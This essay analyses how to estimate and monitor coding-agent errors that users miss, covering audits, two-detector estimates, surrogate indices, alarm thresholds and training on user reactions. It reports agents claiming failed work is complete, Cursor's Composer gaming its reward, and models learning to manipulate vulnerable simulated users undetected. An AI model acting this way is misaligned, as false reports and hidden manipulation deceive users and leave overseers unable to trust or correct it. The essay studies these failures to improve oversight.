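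The team can also get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by dividing the quiet sessions into groups by risk. Say that 5,000 of the 95,000 involved production systems or deletions, and that these contained 600 of the 950 missed errors. Grading 250 of the risky sessions and 750 of the others, then multiplying each group's error rate by its total number of sessions, would estimate the number of missed errors about as precisely as a simple random sample of 1,700. Skipping the ordinary sessions would leave the other 350 errors out of the estimate.

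An audit can't cover sessions missing from the list. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much the abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat could lower their average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If each abandoned session scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9 if they made up 10% of the total, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. A company can do a similar calculation for sessions with deleted or broken logs, using a pessimistic guess at their error rate.

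### Estimating a total from two detectors

Another method takes less work because it needs no sample of quiet sessions. It detects errors in two ways and measures how much the results overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If half of the marked fish are caught again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

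With errors, the calculation is

estimated total = (found by the first detector × found by the second) / found by both.

Because the total is normally unknown, nobody can tell how good the answer is. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is an exception, since all 1,053 commands were dangerous by design. The published counts give this table:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
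|---|---|---|---|
| Tester declined it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An analyst who didn't know the true count would have every number except those that include the 110 dangerous commands that both the testers and the check missed. The analyst would estimate the total as 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, which is only 7% below the true number. But the testers and the check together found 943, so the estimate implies that both missed just 35, less than a third of the real 110.

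The total looks accurate only because the automatic check alone found 89% of the commands. That left little for the method to estimate, and it got most of that wrong.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The estimate of 35 is uncertain because it depends heavily on the six commands that only the testers caught, but its approximate 95% interval, 15 to 80, excludes 110.

A better explanation is that the two detectors, the testers and the automatic check, weren't independent. The calculation works only if the check is equally good at catching the commands that people notice and the ones they miss. In the experiment, it blocked 96% of the commands that testers declined and 88% of those they approved. An analyst who sees only how the check handled the declined commands would take 96% as its success rate for all commands and so underestimate how many it missed.

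The likeliest cause is that some commands looked more dangerous than others. Mixing easy and hard cases is enough to mislead the method, even if the detectors have no influence on each other. In this invented example, each of two detectors catches 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
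| Found by each detector | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 74 |

Separate estimates for obvious and subtle errors are exactly right, but the combined estimate misses a quarter of the errors. A team can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for different types of error, such as deleted data and wrong calculations. It can't do much about differences in difficulty it doesn't know about, and splitting the data leaves very small overlaps. For example, in the column for subtle errors, one more shared case would cut the estimate from 50 to 33.

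The odds that Anthropic's automatic check blocked a command were about three times as high if the tester had declined it. Most pairs of detectors in a real company would be weaker than that check, and this dependence would then make the estimate less accurate. If both detectors had been only as good as the testers, with the same dependence between them, the estimate would have been about 500 of the 1,053 commands.

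User reactions and customer complaints are likely to be linked in this way, because both depend on people noticing the error. Neither is likely to reveal a report that is slightly wrong every month. An estimate from these two sources is best read as a minimum.

Some pairs of detectors have the opposite problem, because a case found by one becomes less likely to reach the other. If a colleague reverts a faulty commit, nobody needs to write a bug fix for it later. Suppose reverts and later fixes each mark 60 of 200 errors, but only six errors appear in both records. The estimate would be 600, three times the true number. In an agent's auto mode the overlap could almost vanish, because users can't decline a command that the automatic check has already blocked. The experiment avoided this by recording what the user and the check would each have done with the same command.

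A team with two detectors can do the calculation in a few minutes, and it may show that many errors are going unnoticed. The calculation can't replace the audit, because only the audit looks at cases that neither detector flagged.

### How often failures pass without a reaction

No published study has run such an audit for consequential errors in everyday coding sessions. Related evidence from chat, benchmarks and code scans suggests that users often say nothing when something has gone wrong.

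The largest count comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether each of 100,000 English conversations had failed. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024. Claude found a failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failed conversations, the failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed.

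In the most common pattern, the user simply left. In others, the AI answered a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind, or gave a wrong answer so confidently that the user accepted it.

The 79% is too high to apply directly to coding agents. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they never responded to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%. They also found that visible failures were more strongly associated with software development than with any other common topic, probably because developers can check the answers and are willing to argue. But chatbot users usually read the code they ask for, while an agent may change 20 files that the user never opens.

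The judgements are less certain than they seem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed in 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations, but both were reading the same short list of features that models had extracted earlier. When they read the original conversations instead, agreement fell to 86%. Agreement between models also doesn't show that a person would call the same conversations failures. The study counts harmless failures too, such as a dull poem, so its results don't give the share of consequential errors that users miss.

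Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The invisible share is weak evidence about users, because no user saw the new answers. The drop in failures is more informative. It would make an audit harder, because reviewers would have to read more sessions to find the same number of errors.

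### Failed work that the agent reports as complete

Users have less reason to react if the agent tells them that everything works. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) measured how often agents do this on long programming tasks. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on the same code, and hidden tests grade every step. In one task, the agent must write a Lua interpreter in Java and then upgrade it to four later versions of the language.

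The researchers ran nine recent models and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the agent's final report in a sample of 2,157 steps, without telling it whether the step had passed.

| Agent's final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Complete, with no shortcoming named | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| None | 19% |
| Cites the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

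Agents made the same unqualified claim of success in 73% of the steps that passed, so the claim is only weak evidence that the work is sound. Overall, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of those reported as complete. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26% of the steps it reported as complete, while Grok 4.7 failed 82%.

In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered that kind of layout, while 22 hidden tests did. A user who ran the public tests would have had no reason to object, just as the agent had no reason to keep working.

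These rates are much too high to apply to ordinary sessions. Each step is a job allotted two to four hours, and a single failed check fails the whole step. Some failed steps contain no errors. In the tasks about making code faster, 88% of the steps that missed full credit produced correct output but didn't beat the speed of a reference solution. No user was present, so Zeng and colleagues can show how often agents report failed work as complete, but not how often a person would believe the report.

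Evidence from real sessions suggests a lower rate for serious cases. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that the agent seriously oversold its success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, a company with 100,000 sessions would have 1,800 such cases.

This 1.8% and the benchmark's 52% measure different things. Hidden tests can expose defects the agent hadn't detected. A reviewer who sees only the transcript can call a claim false if the log contradicts it or shows no attempt to check it, so they would usually miss cases where the agent reported faulty code as finished without having detected the fault. Omitted problems are also harder to spot than invented results, which is another reason to expect undercounting. But a false claim isn't always a consequential error, since the user may have caught it or the code may have worked anyway.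 The audit could sensibly treat false claims as a separate group, sampled at a higher rate and weighted to correct for that.

### Security findings and pushback

Scans of committed code offer a different kind of evidence, because a scanner works the same way whether or not the user reacted. The comparison that Baumann and colleagues made with Semgrep covers three ways of working:

| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
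|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and the agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The researchers put the rate of new findings in almost fully agent-written commits at 3.8 times the rate in commits that people wrote. Even after subtracting fixes, the agent's commits added 0.39 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.08 for people's commits. Yet users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in all three cases.

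The additional findings did not increase pushback, so most of them probably reached the project without a complaint. Security weaknesses are especially easy to miss because the program works normally until someone attacks it.

The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the rate for people's code alone. Together with the other figures in the table, this implies that almost fully agent-written commits account for at most about 6% of all added lines, even though sessions of that kind make up 41% of the dataset. The other commits must therefore be much larger on average. If some of them contain imported libraries or generated files, which have many lines and few findings, the rate for people's code would look lower than the rate for code they typed themselves. A comparison per commit, or one that excluded such files, could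 give a ratio well below 3.8.

The projects and tasks may also differ. Developers who let the agent write everything may be building prototypes in which security hardly matters. As with other Semgrep results, few of the findings are likely to be consequential errors.

Equal pushback rates across three kinds of session also don't prove that pushback is unrelated to security findings within each kind. The dataset allows a more direct test among sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the code. An analyst could compare the pushback rate in sessions whose commits introduced a finding with the rate in sessions of similar length and topic whose commits didn't. Semgrep scans every commit, whether or not the user reacted, so this comparison would avoid verification bias for the kinds of weakness that its rules cover.

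## Testing whether a signal comes early and setting an alarm

A weighted audit can show how many errors users missed, but its results arrive weeks after the sessions. A company that wants to stop a faulty update needs a signal early enough to prevent some of the harm. The table orders the signals by when users usually produce them.

| Signal | When it comes | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
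| Declined command | Before the action | The action itself |
| Interruption | While the agent is working | The rest of the turn |
| Pushback | Usually right after a turn | Use of the faulty work |
| Restored checkpoint | Minutes to hours after the change | Use of the faulty work |
| Revert | Hours to months after the commit | Further damage by the same code |
| Problem report | At any time, often after the damage | The same failure for other users |

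Users usually have little time to interrupt. Anthropic puts the median Claude Code turn at about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. In a turn that long, the user may not interrupt until half an hour after the mistake.

How early a signal must come depends on how soon the harm occurs. A command that empties a database table does its damage immediately, so the user could prevent it only by declining the prompt. The shop's pricing defect did no damage until customers started buying at the wrong price, so pushback or even a revert that same evening would have been early enough.

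An alarm based on how often users react is slower than the reactions themselves. The company needs time to collect enough cases to see a change, and then to find out what caused it. If that takes two weeks, the warning comes two weeks late even if users interrupt the agent within a minute of each mistake.

### Late signals as warnings of the next error

If an agent's pricing error is reverted after two days, the revert comes too late for customers who have already ordered, but it can still be a sign of errors in the agent's other work. An agent that stored missing prices as zero in one program may also have stored missing stock levels as zero in another. An analyst can test this by checking whether commits made soon after a revert contain consequential errors more often than similar commits with no recent revert.

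The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository. Misalignment appeared in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with misalignment, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without it. Each form of misalignment also tended to be followed by the same form. When both sessions had misalignment, malformed commands were about four times as common as usual after a session that contained them, and faulty implementations were 1.6 times as common. Tang and colleagues suggest that such problems recur until someone fixes their source.

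Because the study counts only misalignment that drew pushback, these figures don't show that pushback predicts consequential errors.

The sessions may not influence one another. Suppose that 60% of sessions contain misalignment in half of all projects and 20% do in the other half, regardless of what happened in the previous session. If the two halves have equally many sessions, misalignment will follow 50% of sessions with misalignment and 33% of sessions without it. That is almost exactly the published gap, and it comes entirely from differences between projects, such as a developer who complains a lot.

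An analyst could separate the two explanations by repeatedly shuffling the order of sessions within each project. If the gap is just as large after shuffling, it reflects lasting differences between projects rather than the order of sessions. Tang and colleagues have published labels and session data that reproduce their figures, so others could try this.

The explanation matters for an alarm, which has to detect a change. It matters less for a team deciding which projects to review first, since a project with a history of problems deserves attention either way.

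### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures on its own staff come closer to testing the signal over time. Staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff gave Claude more autonomy and got better results with less intervention.

A more capable agent plausibly explains at least part of the decline in interruptions. Users' growing experience alone probably doesn't explain it, because among Claude Code users in general, experienced people interrupt more often per turn than new ones.

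The figures still don't show that interventions predict consequential errors, because Anthropic measured task success, which can rise even if the agent makes just as many serious errors, such as deleting databases. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged whether each task had succeeded. The users' interventions may have influenced that judgement, as with the SWE-chat success scores. The doubling also applies only to the hardest tasks, while the fall in interventions is an average per session.

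The number of Claude Code users was also growing quickly in the same period, and would correlate with the success rate about as well as interventions do.

### Why a link within sessions is not enough

An update can reduce interruptions without reducing errors, even if interrupted sessions contain more consequential errors than other sessions. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Old version | New version |
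|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an interruption | 20% | 10% |
| Interrupted sessions with a consequential error | 10% | 10% |
| Other sessions with a consequential error | 1% | 3% |
| All sessions with a consequential error | 2.8% | 3.7% |

In both versions, interrupted sessions are riskier than other sessions. But the new version describes its work more convincingly, so users accept more faulty work. Interruptions fall by half while errors rise by about a third. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A *surrogate* is an early measure used in place of a slow outcome, as tumour size may be used in place of survival.

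In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogates, now known as the Prentice criterion. For coding agents, it would require that once we know whether users reacted, knowing which version they used tells us nothing more about the chance of a consequential error:

P(error | signal, version) = P(error | signal).

The figures in the table violate this condition because an uninterrupted session has a 1% risk with the old version and a 3% risk with the new one. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), the criterion requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the early measure and the outcome, and that the change affects the outcome only through the early measure.

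A single measure rarely meets the second restriction, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early measures to predict the slow outcome. The predicted value is the index. The paper used employment in the first six quarters of a California job training experiment to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. This method could have produced the estimate more than seven years sooner, with standard errors 35% smaller.

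A company could build an index for its coding agent by fitting a model to old sessions whose errors it already knows. The model would predict consequential errors from interruptions, pushback, failed tests and early reverts. The company would then give a new version of the agent to a random half of its users and compare the average predicted risk in the two groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the further assumption that the early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment. This assumption would probably fail if the permission mode changed between the two.

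User reactions have another weakness as a leading indicator, because they result from the agent's errors, whereas early employment can help cause later employment. With the invented signal from earlier (75% sensitivity, 25% false alarm rate), doubling the error rate from 4% to 8% of sessions raises the share of sessions with a signal only from 27% to 29%. An index fitted to the old sessions assigns a risk of 11.1% to each session with a signal and 1.4% to every other session, so it would estimate the new error rate at about 4.2% and miss nearly all of the increase.

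If sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same, the earlier correction for mislabelled pushback gives the right error rate, (29% − 25%) / (75% − 25%) = 8%. But if the false alarm rate had risen to 26%, the true error rate would be about 6%. A company therefore has to keep auditing to measure sensitivity and the false alarm rate, and those audits already give it a direct estimate of its error rate.

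### Testing the signal across many updates

A more direct test treats each update as one observation and asks whether a change in the signal predicts the change in confirmed errors:

1. For each update, give the new version to a random half of the users for a few weeks and leave the others on the old one.
2. Measure the difference in the signal between the groups.
3. Count consequential errors in both groups using independent sources, and allow the same time for errors to surface.
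4. After many updates, check whether those that raised the signal most also raised errors most.

Online platforms have long experience with this problem, because they want to know how a change affects users over months but usually test it for only a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts generally preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary usage data. For example, very active users may stay with a service because they have more free time, so activity can look like a cause of loyalty when it isn't. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary usage data sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

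The same experts considered such reversals rare in experiments. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. This supports Netflix's early decisions more strongly than it supports counting interruptions to predict agent errors. Sigerson and colleagues report the 95% in connection with early versions of the outcome itself, whereas an interruption is a different kind of event from the error it might predict, such as a deleted database.

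In one reversal they describe, which is closer to the problem with coding agents, Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer checks on content quality, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. They reacted favourably at first to a feed that served them worse, as a developer might to bad code that runs well in its first week.

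The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For a coding agent, this would be the number of consequential errors confirmed in the first week or two. A user signal is worth the added complexity only if it predicts later errors better than that count. It may well do so, because Sigerson and colleagues note that early measurements of an outcome work poorly for infrequent events.

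The test across updates needs a lot of data. If changes in the signal and changes in errors had a correlation of 0.5, an analyst would need about 29 updates for an 80% chance of detecting the link. Measuring each update's effect on errors also takes many sessions. With 12,000 in each group, as in the earlier trial of a supervisor's advice, 29 updates would require around 700,000 sessions with independently judged outcomes. A company could reduce the number of sessions by including less severe damage or by comparing models that differ a lot, but a signal that separates a current model from a two-year-old one may fail to separate two similar releases.

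Another problem with the fourth step is that one group will, by chance, have slightly harder sessions than the other, and so more interruptions and more errors. The two differences will then be correlated even if no update had any effect. To avoid this, the analyst can randomly split the sessions for each update, then measure the signal in one half and the errors in the other.

Checking only the direction of change can also mislead. If errors fell after 15 of 20 updates, a signal that predicted the direction correctly 15 times did no better than always predicting a decrease.

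### How many turns an alarm needs

A company that accepts a signal, at least for now, has to decide how large a change should trigger an investigation. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of Claude Code turns. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise to 5.5%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise (the power). With independent turns, the number needed in each period is

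7.85 × (0.045 × 0.955 + 0.055 × 0.945) / 0.01² ≈ 7,450,

where 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power.

Turns from the same person aren't independent, since some people interrupt often and others hardly ever do. With 50 turns per user and a correlation of 0.1 between turns by the same user, the company has to multiply the required number of turns by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, which brings it to about 44,000 turns per period, from 880 users.

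At this correlation, comparing two separate groups requires at least 745 users in each, no matter how many turns each user contributes. A company with fewer users would do better to compare the same people before and after an update. If their habits didn't change, the differences between them would cancel out, and about 6,700 turns per period would be enough. Habits do drift, so the number needed is between 6,700 and 44,000 turns per period.

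Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 4.5% to 5.0% takes nearly four times as many turns as detecting a rise to 5.5%.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A company that compares each week with the one before, at 5% significance, will find an average of 2.6 significant differences a year when nothing has changed, about half of them increases. If it tracks six signals, it will find around 16. Lowering the significance level to 1% reduces the total to about three a year, but requires 50% more turns to detect the same change.

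An accurate alarm for interruptions may still be a poor alarm for consequential errors. Suppose one turn in 1,000 contains a consequential error, and users interrupt 30% of the turns with these errors. If the error rate doubled, the interruption rate would rise only from 4.5% to about 4.53%. Detecting that increase would take roughly 10 million independent turns per period.

The alarm is useful mainly when an update makes the agent worse in general, causing many small mistakes along with a few serious ones. It would probably miss a narrow fault, such as a tendency to delete the wrong branches. A company should investigate each confirmed case of severe damage without waiting for the alarm.

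### What to check when the alarm sounds

If the company has already confirmed serious damage, it should return to the previous version first and look for the cause afterwards. Otherwise, it can start with explanations that have nothing to do with the quality of the agent's work:

1. Check whether the interface or the logging has changed. A more prominent stop button could increase interruptions, and a new version of the tool may record them differently.
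2. Compare the rates within each permission mode, since a new default can shift every signal overnight.
3. Compare the same users before and after. New Claude Code users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced ones in about 9%, so if experienced users' share of turns grew by 25 percentage points, the average would rise by a full point. That is as large as the increase the alarm was set to detect.
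4. Check whether the tasks or the length of turns have changed. People may also try harder tasks in the first days after a release. One platform in the study by Sigerson and colleagues disregards the first few days of each experiment for a similar reason.
5. Count how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks more may give users less reason to interrupt, without making fewer errors.
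6. Match what remains against a dated list of updates, keeping in mind that several faults can overlap, as they did in Claude Code in spring 2026.

If none of this explains the rise, reviewers should run a blind audit of random turns from before and after it, with the dates hidden too. If they find more errors in the later sample, the alarm was correct. If they find the same number in both, users may have become less patient. A small sample can confirm a general decline in quality, but it can't rule out a rare and serious fault because it will seldom contain any consequential errors.

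A fall in the signal deserves the same checks as a rise, because fewer interruptions can mean that users have stopped watching the agent. Companies are less likely to investigate a fall, because it looks like good news.

### Training agents on users' reactions

All of these tests assume that the agent's developer isn't using the same reactions to train it, but some developers do. Cursor gives real users versions of its coding model Composer, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model to earn more of them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the project and reduced dissatisfied messages from users by 3.13%.

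The agent may have done better work, but these results can't confirm it, because both measures resemble the user reactions the model was trained to improve. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which alone could have improved users' mood.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. For a while, counting only rejected edits would have suggested an improvement, but Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

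Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. They add that a model that earns more reward is a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. The argument is convincing for faults that users can see, but Jackson and colleagues also say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The developer in the shop was satisfied for two days, so feedback from the first hour would have rewarded the code that gave the stock away.

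Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on simulated coding sessions. The training rewards the model for solving the task and for its coding style and communication, and penalizes habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. A separate evaluation measures how well the model handles interruptions and user feedback. Such training can make an agent more pleasant to work with, so that users object less often even if it makes as many consequential errors as before.

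In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on users' follow-up messages. Their method shows the model the user's next message and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original reply. Training then encourages the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. If a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the method penalises the explanation that the model had added to its answer.

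The study used about 14,000 conversations from WildChat, chosen because they contained feedback. One model's score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on difficult maths and coding questions rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. A smaller model also improved in helpfulness but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the difficult questions. Follow-up messages therefore contain useful information, but a model can become better liked while getting worse at hard technical work.

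Errors that users don't notice are a particular problem for this method. If the conversation ends, the last reply has no follow-up to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that when the user changes the subject, the model often treats this as neutral or mildly positive evidence about its reply. A coding agent trained this way could learn nothing from a hidden defect, or even become slightly more likely to repeat it. The researchers also warn that training on follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading answers.

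Simulations suggest that such behaviour can be hard to spot. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. It is unclear whether coding agents trained on real users' reactions would do the same, but if they did, an average over all users would barely show it.

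A drop in objections after training can therefore have very different causes. The table shows how three of them would affect 1,000 sessions, with the signal used earlier as the starting point. In all three cases, training has reduced the false alarm rate from 25% to 10% because the agent now avoids habits that annoy people.

| | Before training | Agent makes half as many errors | Agent is only more pleasant | Agent's errors are also harder to notice |
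|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a consequential error | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Sessions with a signal | 270 | 113 | 126 | 106 |
| Errors without a signal | 10 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

The number of signals falls by more than half each time and is lowest where users miss the most errors. A company that chose whichever of these agents drew the fewest objections would pick the worst one.

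To tell them apart, the company needs a measure that the developer doesn't train on. Hidden tests and blind audits of random sessions are the best candidates. Leaving one user signal, such as reverts, out of training helps less, because an agent that learns to avoid pushback by making faults harder to see will probably also receive fewer reverts.

Frequent retraining also makes the alarm harder to run. With a new version every five hours, a week of data can cover more than 30 versions, and a faulty one might account for only 3% of the turns. The company therefore has to log which version handled each turn. Even then, the alarm's sensitivity and false alarm rate can change with every version, so the company has to repeat its audits for as long as training continues.
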